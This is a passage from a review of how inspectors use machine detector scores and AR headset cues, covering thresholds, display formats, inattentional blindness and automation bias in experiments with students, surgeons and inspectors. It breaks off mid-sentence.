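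A weighted score uses more of the information. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so the log odds of a defect are the starting log odds plus the logarithms of the machine's and the inspector's likelihood ratios. If the two judgements share evidence, their weights have to be smaller to avoid counting it twice. The method adds little when both judgements are a plain yes or no. In the example, an item flagged by only one of the two has about a 2% chance of being defective, whichever of them flagged it. A weighted score is more useful when both judgements come in degrees, because a strong suspicion from the inspector can then outweigh a middling score from the machine. Collecting such judgements is practical. In a second experiment, Sterchi and colleagues had 124 airport security officers rate their confidence in their decisions about X-ray images. But if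 a formula makes the final decision, the inspector only contributes to the result and no longer checks it.

*Careful Judge* (2026) studies another rule, in which the machine decides the cases where its confidence exceeds a set level and people review the rest. To help set that level, the method assigns each past case zero if the machine was right and the machine's confidence if it was wrong, so confident mistakes count most. The rule reduces double counting because people no longer weigh the machine's answer in every case, but nobody looks at a cracked part that the machine has confidently passed.

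### Setting the threshold

The machine in the example marks 90% of defects. Under the usual assumptions behind d′, the measure of sensitivity, lowering its threshold to mark 95% of defects would also increase false marks from 99 to 178, or 18% of sound items. If the inspector still found 80% of unmarked defects, total misses would fall from 2% to 1% of defects. But if checking the extra marks took so much time that the inspector found only 60% of unmarked defects, misses would be back at 2%.

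How likely a defect must be to justify a check depends on how much worse it is to miss a defect than to check a sound item. Suppose it is 100 times worse, and that a check always finds the defect. An item is then worth checking if its odds of being defective are above 1 to 100. Marked items, at 1 to 11, are well above that threshold, while unmarked items, at 1 to 891, are below it. If a miss is 1,000 times worse, as it might be for an aircraft part, every item is worth checking, whether or not the machine has marked it.

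*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (2024) reports five experiments for Sandia National Laboratories in which people consistently had more trouble noticing a detector's misses than its false alarms. They searched images for a letter T among L shapes, with boxes representing the detector's output. Warning them about particular kinds of error made very little difference. The difficulty with misses favours a somewhat lower threshold than the detector's error rates alone would suggest, provided that inspectors do not start ignoring the extra marks. The experiments used a simple search task on a screen, so they do not show how much lower the threshold should be.

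### Scores that choose what to inspect

Organisations also use risk scores to choose which items anyone looks at, whereas the inspectors discussed so far could still look at everything. Many customs services sort consignments by risk into coloured channels. Typically, officers release green consignments without examination, check the documents for yellow ones and physically examine red ones.

If an organisation used the example machine in this way and inspected only marked items, it would cut inspections by 89%. It would also miss at least 10% of the defects, however good its inspectors were, because no one would check the other 892 items. The organisation could not detect this loss from its records, which would contain results only for marked items. Inspecting a random sample of unmarked items can help estimate how many defects are missed. Defects would also be present in 8% of the items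 inspectors see, up from 1%, which would probably make them more willing to report a defect.

India's customs service uses scores both to select cargo for scanning and to help officers judge the X-ray images. According to *Artificial intelligence-based X-ray image analytics solution* (Utpat, Dhamanikar and Vijayakumar, 2026), a national targeting centre sets the risk criteria for selection, and several AI models then analyse each image. One identifies the products and suggests their customs classification, one pinpoints objects in the container, one checks whether the load is as uniform as the declared goods should be, and one looks for weight discrepancies. Officers receive these results while examining the image using their own expertise, then decide whether it is "suspicious" or "not suspicious". They have found firecrackers declared as miscellaneous items and cigarettes hidden among air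 fresheners.

This arrangement could lead an officer to count the same evidence twice. Two of the image models compare the X-ray with the declaration. If the selection criteria also use the declaration, an odd description of the goods could first get a container scanned and then make its image look suspicious. An officer who treated these as two independent warnings would overestimate the risk.

Utpat and colleagues, who work for the service, report a higher hit rate, which they define as the share of the AI's predictions that lead officers to an irregularity. In the worked example, the hit rate is 8%, the share of marks that are correct, not 90%, the share of defects that the machine marks. Raising the threshold usually improves the hit rate but lets more contraband through, so the hit rate doesn't measure how much the system misses.

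### Boxes, graded highlights and numbers

Designers can show a risk score as a box on everything above the threshold, as a highlight that grows stronger with the score, or as a number. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* describes an early graded display, in which marks on breast X-rays varied in size with the estimated likelihood of cancer.

Kneusel and Mozer compared boxes with graded highlights in seven experiments. In three of them, people recruited online searched satellite photographs for McDonald's restaurants, helped by a neural network that scored each part of the picture. In one version, red boxes surrounded everything that scored above 0.5, typically six places in a photograph that contained at most one restaurant. In another, which Kneusel and Mozer call soft highlighting, a red tint grew stronger with the score and left the detail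 underneath visible.

In the sixth experiment, 90 people searched 36 photographs each, two-thirds of which contained a restaurant. They found 70.7% of the restaurants with the tint, 62.8% with boxes and 43.9% with no help. The tint also worked better than boxes or no help for restaurants that scored below 0.5, which the software would not have boxed. But when a photograph contained no restaurant, people took longer with the tint (11.3 seconds) than with boxes (9.6 seconds).

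Participants in that experiment heard a buzzer as soon as they clicked on the wrong place. The seventh experiment, with another 90 people, withheld feedback until participants had given their final answer. The share of restaurants found fell to 34% with the tint, 29% with boxes and 18% without help. Both highlights led to more false alarms than no highlight. Average sensitivity was slightly higher with the tint than with boxes (a d′ of 2.60 against 2.45), but the difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. With either highlight, people were better at telling restaurants from other buildings than unaided people or the network alone.

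These results are good evidence that graded highlights help novices search a picture on a desktop screen, but weaker evidence about experts, rare defects or headsets. A tint is easy to add to an X-ray image, but a see-through headset has to add coloured light to a real surface, and faint shades may disappear in sunlight.

Where the score appears also matters. Gastelum (2020) described a Sandia experiment with simulated detector output in five forms: a box, a heat map and a coloured mask on the image, and a bar chart and a line of text beside it. The forms on the image generally improved people's speed and accuracy more. When the output was correct and a target was present, accuracy across all forms rose from 74% to over 90%. When the detector missed the real target and marked something else, accuracy fell slightly below the unaided level.

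Numerical confidence values have worked less well. *Evaluating the Impact of Algorithm Confidence Ratings on Human Decision Making* (Jones, Trumbo and colleagues, 2021) reports another Sandia experiment, in which people saw confidence values that were appropriate, too high, too low or random, or saw none. Random values probably harmed performance, and the others probably helped people stay accurate over time. But appropriate values worked no better than values that were consistently too high or too low.

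One possible explanation is that people can correct a consistent bias. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people online, who judged from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was right. The question was which colour of dot was more numerous, but the numbers were equal, so participants could not check the answer by looking. After each of the 50 trials, they found out whether they had been correct. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, about the same as with an unbiased one. When high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, accuracy reached only 69%, and 44% of participants never learned the pattern.

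Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula in log odds:

log odds that the AI is right = b + w × log odds of its stated confidence

b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to differences in its confidence. Both change as the person learns when the AI was right. Inspectors seldom get this feedback. A bridge inspector, for example, may never learn whether a faint line was a crack, and so has little chance to correct a biased score. Calibration therefore matters more in inspection than these two experiments might suggest.

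A number can also change how often people follow advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students choose between uncrewed vehicles for a mission with the help of software that was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident, which they knew meant 60% or 90%. Seeing the confidence level had no overall effect on accuracy, speed or workload, but it did affect how often students followed the advice. When the software was highly confident, they accepted 91% of its correct advice, compared with 87% when it was less confident, but they rejected only 64% of its wrong advice, compared with 74%. Tatasciore and colleagues cite earlier studies with mixed results, including one in which pilots commonly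 rejected low-confidence advice about ice on the aircraft, even when it was right.

These results may differ from Kneusel and Mozer's because the tasks were different. A graded highlight helps people search by showing them where to look first. The students had nothing to search for, and the confidence label gave them no new facts about either vehicle.

Even well-calibrated numbers may not affect decisions as designers intend. Nizri and colleagues showed people rain forecasts or predictions about whether borrowers would repay loans, and asked how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity or approve the loan. Their answers moved closer to the predictions only when the researchers also adjusted the calibrated numbers for the way people misjudge probabilities, for example by showing 90% for a true 80% if people tend to treat 90% as 80%. Participants' stated trust did not change. Inspectors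 who used an adjusted number in Bayes' rule would get the wrong answer, because it would no longer be the real probability, and following a prediction more closely helps only when the prediction is good.

People can be more cautious when they see a probability as a picture than as a number. *When Does Seeing Become Believing?* (Matzen, 2022) describes experiments in which people decided whether to leave an imaginary house threatened by wildfire. They were more likely to leave when they saw the risk as a grid of symbols than when they read the same risk as a frequency, and drawings of houses had a stronger effect than plain squares. If inspectors react the same way, replacing a percentage with a coloured patch could lead them to reject more parts, even though the detector's scores don't change.

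## How head-worn displays change what inspectors notice

Even a correct, accurately placed mark can lead an inspector to miss something else, because graphics take up part of the wearer's view and attention. They also save the wearer from looking away from the object, which is the main reason to use a head-worn display.

### Less looking back and forth

An inspector with a drawing on a tablet has to look down, find the right detail, remember it, look up and find the matching spot on the object. Psychologists call this work information access effort. A head-worn display removes most of it by putting the drawing in front of the object.

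*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Cost and Benefits of Overlay versus Separate Displays* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) pooled 82 results from 17 studies. *Clutter costs in head-mounted displays* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) draws on this and other earlier work, and describes head-worn displays as generally better than a tablet or a screen off to one side, especially when people have to combine information from the display and the scene. Checking whether a bolt is where the drawing shows it is one such task. Correct guidance can make a search much faster. NUILab, a research group that studies AR, reports that a line directing people's gaze cut about 7.5 seconds from a search for several targets spread all around them.

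Aviation has a longer record with similar displays. A head-up display shows flight information on glass in front of the pilot instead of on the instrument panel below. Fadden, Wickens and Ververs (2000), in *Costs and Benefits of Head up Displays*, pooled every study they could find that compared the two positions using equivalent information. The head-up position was better for most tasks, but not for holding the flight path while cruising or for noticing completely unexpected events during the final approach to landing. Graphics that lined up with the scene, such as an outline drawn over the real runway, worked better than graphics that did not.

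### Why sharing a line of sight is not enough

A pilot on final approach looks straight at the runway, but a display in the same line of sight can make events there harder to notice. Fadden and colleagues attribute this to a form of attentional tunnelling, in which one display or task holds a person's attention for so long that they miss other important events. In this case, the pilot's attention stays on the display's symbols. Failing to notice something in plain view because attention is elsewhere is called inattentional blindness.

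People can look directly at an object and still fail to notice it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for small growths. The last set of scans also contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of a typical growth. Twenty of the radiologists missed the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked right at it.

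Sun, Wu and Spence (2015), in *The Commingled Division of Visual Attention*, measured how the effect depends on the difficulty of the main task. They showed 45 students up to eight black spots on a desktop screen, too briefly for the eyes to move, and asked how many there were. On the eighth trial, an outlined square appeared among the spots without warning. Of the students with two spots to count, 47% reported the square, compared with 27% of those with five and 7% of those with eight. Each figure comes from only 15 students, but the square was certainly visible, since the students reported it 99.8% of the time when they no longer had to count.

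Once the students knew that the square might appear, they noticed it far more often. Over the next 486 trials, they caught it 93% of the times it appeared, although it was present in fewer than one trial in twelve. But when it appeared, they counted the spots less accurately (72% correct instead of 76%) and took 1.3 seconds to answer instead of 0.9. Another 45 students had to say which of three shapes they had seen, and their counting accuracy fell by ten percentage points when a shape appeared. One theory of attention holds that the main task gets as much attention as it needs and everything else gets what is left. These results fit better with a theory in which everything in view competes for attention, so that a secondary object can also draw attention away from the main task. A label on an inspector's display can therefore interfere with examining a weld, even if the inspector considers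 the weld more important.

The eyes can also focus at only one distance at a time. A see-through headset typically shows its image at a fixed optical distance, which may be much farther away than a part in the inspector's hand. *Effects of Depth Layer Switching between an Optical See-Through Head-Mounted Display* (2019) reports that people were worse at combining information, and rated the work as harder, when some of the information was in the headset and some was on another display close to the body. Matching the two distances would probably not remove all of the difficulty, because earlier research found some even when the distances were the same.

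### Clutter against scanning

When a head-worn display moves information into the line of sight, the wearer scans less but has to see the object through the graphics and pick out the graphics against the object. Researchers call this the scan-clutter trade-off. In *Quantitative effects of overlay clutter and information access effort*, which reports two experiments with maps, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2024) warn that the clutter may cancel out the benefit of less scanning.

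The 2025 experiment tested the trade-off on a HoloLens 2. Warden and colleagues showed students a map and a landscape photograph, either side by side or with the map floating about 32 cm in front of the photograph. Some questions required finding a camouflaged soldier or vehicle in the photograph, and others required reading the map. No question required both, so any slowing with the overlay reflected clutter. The 49 students in the analysis averaged 7.90 seconds with the overlay and 7.45 seconds with the pictures side by side. With the overlay, they made more errors when searching the photograph and fewer when reading the map.

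The map never covered a target, so a blocked view did not cause the extra search errors. Warden and colleagues suggest that people prioritise whatever seems closest to their body. The targets were also camouflaged, while the map had bold labels, which may have made searching the photograph easier to disrupt than reading the map. Under either explanation, an inspector could be more likely to miss a hairline crack behind a panel of text. More clutter in either picture made students slower and less accurate. The researchers measured clutter by how much colour, brightness and line direction varied across an image, and a developer could apply the same measure to a proposed inspection display.

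In an earlier experiment, the group showed similar pictures on a flat desktop screen, where overlays caused more errors than in the headset. The headset's advantage probably comes from showing each eye a slightly different picture, which makes the map stand out in front of the scene. The paper's discussion describes the performance loss from overlays as eliminated, but its results still include the delay of nearly half a second. Depth may help less with a box fixed to a weld, because both are at the same depth.

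Whether a permanent overlay is worthwhile depends partly on how often the inspector needs the information it shows. Suppose glancing down at a tablet and back takes 1.5 seconds, and the overlay slows every check by 0.45 seconds. The overlay then saves time only if the inspector would otherwise look at the tablet in more than 30% of checks. An inspector who consults the drawing once in ten welds would do better with the tablet, or with an overlay that appears on request.

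Choosing where to place a cue in the display involves a similar trade-off. *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023) explains that a cue in the centre of the view takes less effort to consult than one lower down, but clutters the area where the wearer is looking.

A headset can also draw only within a small area. The HoloLens 2 display covers 43 degrees by 29, or about 1.6 metres by one at a distance of two metres. At that distance, an inspector facing the middle of a four-metre beam sees the whole beam but only the marks on its central 40%. The ends look unmarked until the inspector turns towards them, even if the software has found cracks there. The inspector therefore has to remember which parts of the beam the display has covered.

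### A word in the corner of the eye

Smart glasses usually show much less than a headset, perhaps a part number or a risk score. Lewis and Neider (2016), in *Through the Google Glass*, ran five experiments with 363 students to test whether showing so little is still distracting. Google Glass has a tiny display in front of one eye, and in these experiments its picture was about 2.5 degrees wide, slightly more than the width of a thumb at arm's length. The students searched a desktop screen for a letter T among dozens of L shapes and reported which way it was turned. In some groups, a single word appeared on the glasses for two seconds during each search.

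| Experiment | What was new | Search time without glasses | Search time with words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A surprise memory test on the words | 5.4 s | 5.8 to 5.9 s |
| 2 | Students knew about the memory test | 5.3 s | 5.6 to 6.0 s |
| 3 | Words appeared up to half a second before or after the search began | 5.4 s | 5.9 to 6.0 s |
| 4 | The T was red and easy to find | 0.9 s | 1.1 s |
| 5 | A row of symbols filled the display between words | 5.1 s | 5.6 to 5.7 s |

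The words slowed the search in every experiment, even for students told to ignore them. Wearing the glasses with a blank display made no reliable difference, so the words caused the delay, not the hardware. In the memory tests, students recognised the words more often than chance, which confirms that they had read at least some of them. In the fifth experiment, filling the blank display made each word appear less abruptly, but the delay remained.

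Accuracy did not change in any of the five experiments. The delay was about the same with 50 letters on the screen as with 80, which suggests a single pause to read the word more than a slower search throughout. An inspector with unlimited time might lose only half a second. On a conveyor belt, the same delay leaves half a second less to look at the part before it moves on, and a score that changes with every part would cause the delay every time. The words in these experiments were never useful, though, and a correct cue might save more time than it takes to read.

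### Showing the graphics to one eye

The timing of a graphic can also hide a change in the scene. A sudden change normally attracts attention, but people often miss it if something else flashes up at the same instant, a failure known as change blindness. An inspector watching a machine might miss a valve moving just as a notification appears.

Kitamura, Kinosada and Shinohara (2019), in *Monocular Presentation Attenuates Change Blindness During the Use of Augmented Reality*, tested whether leaving one eye uncovered would help people notice changes. They showed 36 students pairs of photographs that differed in one detail, such as the colour or position of an object. The two versions alternated every second until the student spotted the difference. One group of 12 saw a translucent grey rectangle over the picture with both eyes for the first quarter of a second after each switch. Another 12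 saw the rectangle with the right eye only, and the rest did not see it.

Students who saw the rectangle with both eyes needed an average of 4.2 alternations when it was brightest and 3.1 when it was dimmest. Those who saw it with one eye needed fewer at every brightness, and their results did not differ significantly from those of students who saw no rectangle. When the two eyes receive very different pictures, the brain tends to suppress one. Here it probably suppressed the plain grey rectangle rather than the detailed photograph, so students could still see the change with the uncovered eye.

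Real inspection graphics have colours, edges and meaning, so they might suppress the other eye's view of the scene. Inspectors also have to read them, whereas the students could ignore the rectangle. Google Glass shows its picture to only one eye, yet it still slowed students' searches in Lewis and Neider's experiments. Showing a graphic to one eye may therefore help when the graphic briefly covers the scene, but it is unlikely to stop reading the graphic from slowing inspectors down. Kitamura and colleagues add that rivalry between the eyes might tire people, but they did not test this.

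### What surgeons missed

Surgeons, like inspectors, examine a real object for a particular purpose but should also notice anything else that is wrong. Hults and colleagues review four studies of whether AR guidance makes surgeons and trainees miss unexpected objects. The table shows how many people in each group noticed the unexpected object.

| Study | Unexpected object | Without an overlay | With an overlay |
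|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues, 2013 | A screw or a displaced optic nerve | 12 of 17 | 1 of 15 |
| Dixon and colleagues, later study | A screw | 15 of 25, with guidance on a second monitor | 8 of 25 |
| Marcus and colleagues | A surgical clip | 9 of 10 with no guidance, 4 of 10 with guidance on a separate screen | 10 of 30 |
| Hughes-Hallett and colleagues | A swab at the edge of the view | 7 of 24 | 12 of 49 |

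In the 2013 study, ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees steered a small camera to a target inside a model of a human head. Fifteen of them saw outlines of nearby arteries and nerves on the picture. They steered more accurately than the others, but only one noticed either of the two unexpected objects, even when the researchers asked about them specifically. One of the objects was a displaced nerve, a serious complication that a surgeon would need to know about.

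The AR group in that comparison differed in two ways, because it had both an overlay and extra information. The later Dixon study gave everyone the same information and varied only its position. Fewer people noticed the screw when they used the overlay, but with 25 people in each group, this is only borderline evidence of a difference. Almost nobody in either group noticed the nerve. The overlay no longer improved steering, which suggests that the earlier gain came from the information, not its position.

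Marcus and colleagues' results suggest that the information itself affects what people miss more than the type of display does. Their participants, medical students and junior doctors, worked faster and more precisely with any form of guidance, but they missed the clip about as often when the guidance was on a separate screen as when it was over the scene. Replacing a tablet with a headset might therefore change little about what a factory's inspectors overlook, while introducing guidance for the first time might change a good deal. Each group had ten people, so this is only a possibility.

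Hughes-Hallett and colleagues found no effect of overlays. They showed 73 surgeons and trainees a video of an operation, and about a quarter noticed the swab with or without an overlay. Workload mattered far more. Three of the 39 who had to count the movements of two instruments noticed the swab, compared with 16 of the 34 who only watched. About 90% noticed a stitch in the centre of the picture under either workload. The researchers suggest that earlier AR systems did harm partly by giving surgeons more to do, such as keeping a tracking device in view of a camera. An inspector who has to pinch, point and reopen lost menus has similar extra work, so simpler controls might reduce misses without any change to the overlay.

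Hults and colleagues also question whether these studies strictly measured inattentional blindness. Three of the four used two unexpected objects, and anyone who noticed one had a reason to look for another. It was sometimes unclear which question the researchers used to decide whether someone had noticed an object. These problems make the exact rates uncertain, but they do not explain why 12 of 17 people noticed something without the overlay and only one of 15 did with it.

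Experience may not do much to keep inspectors from missing unexpected things. The surgical studies had too few people to compare experts with trainees reliably. In a simulated traffic stop that Hults and colleagues describe, where nobody wore a display, 58% of police trainees and a third of experienced officers failed to notice a gun on the car's dashboard. People more often notice unexpected things that resemble what they are looking for, so an inspector whose display keeps outlining thin, dark cracks might become less likely to notice a pale patch of leaking salts, though none of these studies tested this.

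### A map for nuclear inspectors

Nuclear inspectors' formal duties include noticing what nobody has pointed out. According to *Testing Human Performance in Simulated In-Field Safeguards Information Environments*, by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues at Sandia, inspectors used to check that a country's declaration was correct, but the discovery of Iraq's weapons programme in the early 1990s meant they also had to look for signs of undeclared activities. Others had already proposed AR headsets for this work, but the Sandia researchers wanted tests of whether they improved inspectors' awareness of their surroundings.

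Sandia then tested a simpler aid, a paper map, because inspectors usually cannot take electronic devices into nuclear facilities. In *Where are we going and where have we been?*, Stites, Matzen and Gastelum (2020) led 120 Sandia employees, none of them inspectors, one at a time along a 200-metre route through a former nuclear facility. The guide pointed out eight landmarks, such as an overhead crane, and walked past eight others without comment. Some participants carried a map, some had studied one beforehand, and some had none. Afterwards they looked at photographs and said which objects they had seen.

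Participants took about the same time to recognise landmarks the guide had pointed out, with or without a map. For other landmarks, correct answers took an average of 2.5 seconds for participants without a map and 4.2 seconds for those who had carried a simple one. Stites and colleagues conclude that the map carriers had paid less attention to their surroundings. But map carriers were not significantly worse at telling objects they had passed from objects they had not, so the results are evidence that they remembered objects less well, not that they missed more of them. A Sandia National Laboratories press release, *How to multitask when nuclear nonproliferation is on the line*, makes the stronger claim that using a map limits awareness of the surroundings.

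The map helped only people with a good sense of direction. Their average error in pointing towards a landmark fell from 43 degrees without a map to 24 degrees with a simple one in hand. Studying the map beforehand helped them just as much as carrying it, and did not significantly slow recognition.

Carrying a map also did not ensure that people checked it against the building. The route passed through a spot where the simple map showed a wall that no longer existed. When participants later had to mark differences between the map and the building, only 37 of the 120 noted the missing wall, and those who had carried a map did no better than the rest. An AR overlay of the same map would show the false wall directly in the inspector's path, where it would be much harder to overlook. But the overlay might also draw more attention away from unmarked equipment than a paper map does, and the experiment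 cannot show which effect would matter more.

Stites and colleagues advise inspectors with a good sense of direction to study a simple map before they enter and to consult it during the inspection only if they have to. They advise inspectors with a poor sense of direction not to use a map at all, because even trying to keep the layout in mind made that group do worse on several of the tests. In a team, one inspector with a good sense of direction can follow the map while the others watch the building.

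## What people do when an overlay cue is wrong

Inspectors follow a wrong cue to the wrong object as quickly as they follow a correct one, and how much harm this does depends on whether they notice the error. Researchers have tested this with several kinds of cue in AR headsets, but mostly on students doing tasks that only resemble inspection.

### The time a cue saves

A simple model of visual search assumes that people check objects one at a time until they find the target:

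Unaided search time = a + nT/2

n is the number of objects other than the target, and T is the time it takes to look at one of them and rule it out. On average, people find the target after checking half the objects, which is why the formula divides by two. The constant a covers everything else, mainly confirming that the object is the target and responding. A perfect cue leaves only one object to check:

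Search time with a perfect cue = a + T

In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden and colleagues calculated from an earlier headset study that confirming and responding took 4.6 seconds (a) and inspecting each object took 0.29 seconds (T). With 48 objects, their model predicts a total time of 11.6 seconds without a cue and 4.9 seconds with a perfect one. Confirming and responding make up 94% of the 4.9 seconds, so once a cue has removed the search, people can save much more time only by checking less carefully.

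Rejecting a wrong cue can take almost four times as long as accepting it. *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, a doctoral thesis (Warden, 2024), also gives the formula for searches in which the target is missing. People then have to check every object to be sure, which takes a + nT, or 18.5 seconds with the same figures. Checking would still be worthwhile if 17% of cues were wrong and the target was missing in each of those searches. Someone who caught every wrong cue would average 7.2 seconds per search, compared with 12.7 seconds for someone with no cues.

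These figures are rough. Warden and colleagues put T at 0.33 or 0.40 seconds elsewhere in their paper, and people do not check objects one by one when a bright colour or unusual size lets them dismiss several at a glance.

### An arrow, a map and a picture

Warden and colleagues tested three cues on 56 psychology students wearing a HoloLens 2. Each student sat facing a half-circle of 48 objects made of coloured toy blocks, placed on the floor, a table and a shelf. Before each search, the headset showed a picture of the target for five seconds. The student then had to find the target, look straight at it and press a button. Many of the objects looked alike, and without a cue the students chose correctly only 65% of the time.

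One cue was an arrow fixed to the world, which kept pointing at the target however the student's head turned. The other two were fixed to the display. The map showed the room from above, with a yellow box around the target. The picture simply kept the target's appearance in view and gave no location. In the search-time model, the map adds the time it takes to work out which spot in the room matches the marked spot. The picture leaves most of the search in place:

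Search time with a picture = a′ + (n − x)T/2

x is the number of objects the student can dismiss at a glance, perhaps because they are the wrong colour. a′ is a longer confirmation time, because the student can compare the object with the picture feature by feature.

The cues were always right for half the students and wrong on 17% of trials for the other half, whose instructions warned that this could happen. On the trials with wrong cues, the target was not in the room, and the cue indicated a look-alike that differed from it in two features, such as a colour and a shape. To respond correctly, students had to select a plain blue block, which meant "not present".

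When the cues were right, the arrow worked best. Students found the target fastest with it and chose correctly 89% of the time. They took a couple of seconds longer with the map. They were slower with the picture than with no cue, but chose correctly 80% of the time. When the cues were wrong, students did best with the picture.

| When the cue was wrong | Arrow | Map | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|
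| Correct responses | 13% | About the same as the arrow | 43% |
| Average time when students rejected the cue | 41 s | 38 s | 52 s |
| Average time when students made an error | 11 s | 15 s | 38 s |

Students who followed a wrong arrow took about as long as those who followed a correct one, which suggests that they checked very little. Those who caught the error took over three times as long, an extra half-minute. That delay is a strong incentive not to question an arrow, especially for an inspector with parts waiting.

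Each student saw only two wrong cues of each type, which makes 56 trials per type. The 41-second average therefore rests on only about seven trials (13% of 56). The paper also gives accuracy with a wrong picture cue as 43%, but states elsewhere that students correctly chose the blue block in 57% of those trials. The 43% figure fits better with the overall share of wrong cues that students caught, which was 23% across the three types. By either figure, students caught far more errors with the picture than with the arrow.

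Students followed a wrong map about as often as a wrong arrow. This counts against Warden and colleagues' suggestion that people follow an arrow so readily because it is realistic and needs no interpretation, since the map is fixed to the display and takes effort to interpret. With either cue, students had to compare an object with a fading memory of the target, whereas the picture let them compare the two directly. Some students may have checked the look-alike and still mistaken it for the target.

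The researchers used the unaided error rate of about 30% to estimate that automation bias explains roughly half of the errors made with a wrong picture and most of those made with a wrong arrow or map. Their estimate is probably too high, because a look-alike block is harder to reject than an average one.

The experiment is closer to checking which of two almost identical versions of a part a factory has fitted than to looking for cracks. Inspectors do not usually have to memorise a picture before looking for cracks, because they know from experience what a crack looks like.

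Military research had found a similar trade-off two decades earlier. Warden and colleagues describe an experiment in which soldiers looked for enemy targets using a cue that was right 85% of the time. An arrow in an AR headset helped them more than a handheld display when the cue was right, but did more harm when the cue falsely marked something as a target. The paper credits this result to Yeh and Wickens (2001), but Warden describes the 2001 experiment differently, as a simulated flight over varied terrain in which people accepted 40% of wrongly cued objects as targets. The headset and handheld comparison better fits the title of a 2003 study by Yeh and colleagues, *Head Up Versus Head Down*.

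According to Warden, both studies also found that unreliable cues made people less likely to miss important targets that had no cue, possibly because people trusted the cues less and looked around more. An inspector who has seen the software fail may therefore search unmarked steel more carefully than one who has not.

### Errors from a real detector

Warden and colleagues chose which cues would be wrong, whereas the wrong cues in *Cooking Up a Better AR Experience* (Raikwar, 2024) were the mistakes of a working detector. These might be easier or harder to spot than errors planned by a researcher. The arrow could also move if the wearer turned towards the true target, because the camera then got a better view.

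The 53 participants, most of them students, searched for 40 block objects while wearing a Varjo XR-3, a headset that shows the room through cameras. For 28 of them, an arrow always pointed to the right object. For the other 25, the arrow pointed to the object chosen by a small neural network trained only on computer-generated images. The network was right 88.9% of the time, which is a poor guide to the accuracy of current detectors. Everyone also searched without an arrow.

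| | Correct without arrow | Correct with arrow | Time without arrow | Time with arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect arrow | 88% | 99% | 9.2 s | 3.7 s |
| Detector's arrow | 90% | 91% | 9.7 s | 8.3 s |

A detector error rate of 11% removed almost all the gain in accuracy and most of the gain in speed. Following the detector every time would have given 89% correct, so people and detector together did barely better than either alone. The speed gain shrank partly because participants hesitated even when the arrow was right, taking 7.3 seconds.

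When the arrow was wrong, participants found the true target only 33% of the time and took 16.3 seconds. The longer time shows that many of them suspected an error. Raikwar suggests that some looked for the right object, failed to find it and then accepted the arrow's choice. By then, their memory of the target had probably faded. About four in five of the group's errors occurred on the one trial in nine when the arrow was wrong.

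Some of Raikwar's figures conflict. The thesis gives accuracy as 88.3% when the arrow was right, but the group's overall average of 91% would require about 98%. It also states that participants followed 88 of 112 wrong arrows, which would make their accuracy with a wrong arrow at most 21%, not 33%. By any of these figures, participants did far worse with a wrong arrow than with none.

Participants responded correctly to 33% of the wrong arrows from Raikwar's real detector, but to only 13% of the planned errors in Warden and colleagues' experiment. This suggests that automation bias was weaker with the real detector, although Raikwar concludes that it was stronger. The two results are hard to compare, because Raikwar's participants had a wider field of view and their true target was still in the room, so anyone who doubted the arrow could still look for it.

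### One cue or two

An inspector often needs to know both which way to turn and exactly where to look. For a thesis, Warden tested whether two cues work better than one, in experiments on a wide desktop screen (47 students analysed), a HoloLens 2 (33) and a virtual reality headset (40). The students searched outdoor scenes for a particular object, such as a rock, a log or a piece of scrap.

A map and an arrow in the middle of the display gave only a general direction or position. Other cues marked the exact object with a small arrow above it, an outline around it or a line running to it from the centre of the view. A dual cue combined one of each kind. Every student used the cues in one block of trials where they were always right and another where they were wrong one time in six. When a dual cue was wrong, both parts indicated the same wrong object, while the true target was elsewhere in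 the scene.

The second cue helped most on the HoloLens 2, where it cut students' time from 5.2 to 4.0 seconds and their error rate from 8.8% to 6.4%. This is probably because an outline can lie outside the headset's small display area, and the other cue shows which way to turn. On the desktop screen and in virtual reality, an exact cue alone worked as well as the pair, probably because students could see it out of the corner of an eye.

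The HoloLens 2 results also seem to show a large advantage for cues fixed to the world. When every cue was right, students took 2.9 seconds with the line and made errors on 1.6% of trials. With the map, which was fixed to the display, they took 7.4 seconds and made errors on 13%. Without a cue, they took 9.1 seconds and made errors on 26%.

But the line also marked the exact object, while the map showed only roughly where it was. The virtual reality experiment helps separate these two differences. Its central arrow was fixed to the world but gave only a direction, and students took 10.3 seconds with it, about as long as with a map. With the line or the small arrow above the object, they took 7.0 seconds. The precision of a cue may therefore matter more than whether it is fixed to the world or the display.

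Precise cues fixed to the world must also mark the right object. When objects are close together, a slight change in viewpoint can make an arrow seem to point at the neighbouring one, so Warden and colleagues spaced out their blocks.

In Warden's thesis, students wearing a HoloLens 2 chose the wrong object or none in 51% of trials when the cues were wrong, about twice the error rate without cues. The line was the most helpful single cue, but it did not cause significantly more errors than the central arrow or the map when it was wrong. This is weak evidence that the three are equally risky, because each student saw only one wrong example of each cue.

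Pooling the three experiments gave a more sensitive test of the dual cues. When the cues were wrong, students made slightly more errors with two than with one. Both cues came from the same source, so anyone who took the second as confirmation of the first was counting the same evidence twice.

The students also had to report explosive devices, which the cues never marked. They missed 65% of these devices when wearing the HoloLens 2. Cueing the ordinary target did not significantly increase these misses, even with all three experiments pooled, so Warden found little evidence of attentional tunnelling.

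### A view through the walls

A picture of the target makes a wrong cue easier to catch because it gives people something to check against. An overlay can have the opposite effect if it makes the evidence harder to read. Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, asked 32 people aged 18 to 28 to choose between four virtual coffee machines in a real two-storey building. They had 20 seconds to decide which machine would give them a coffee soonest:

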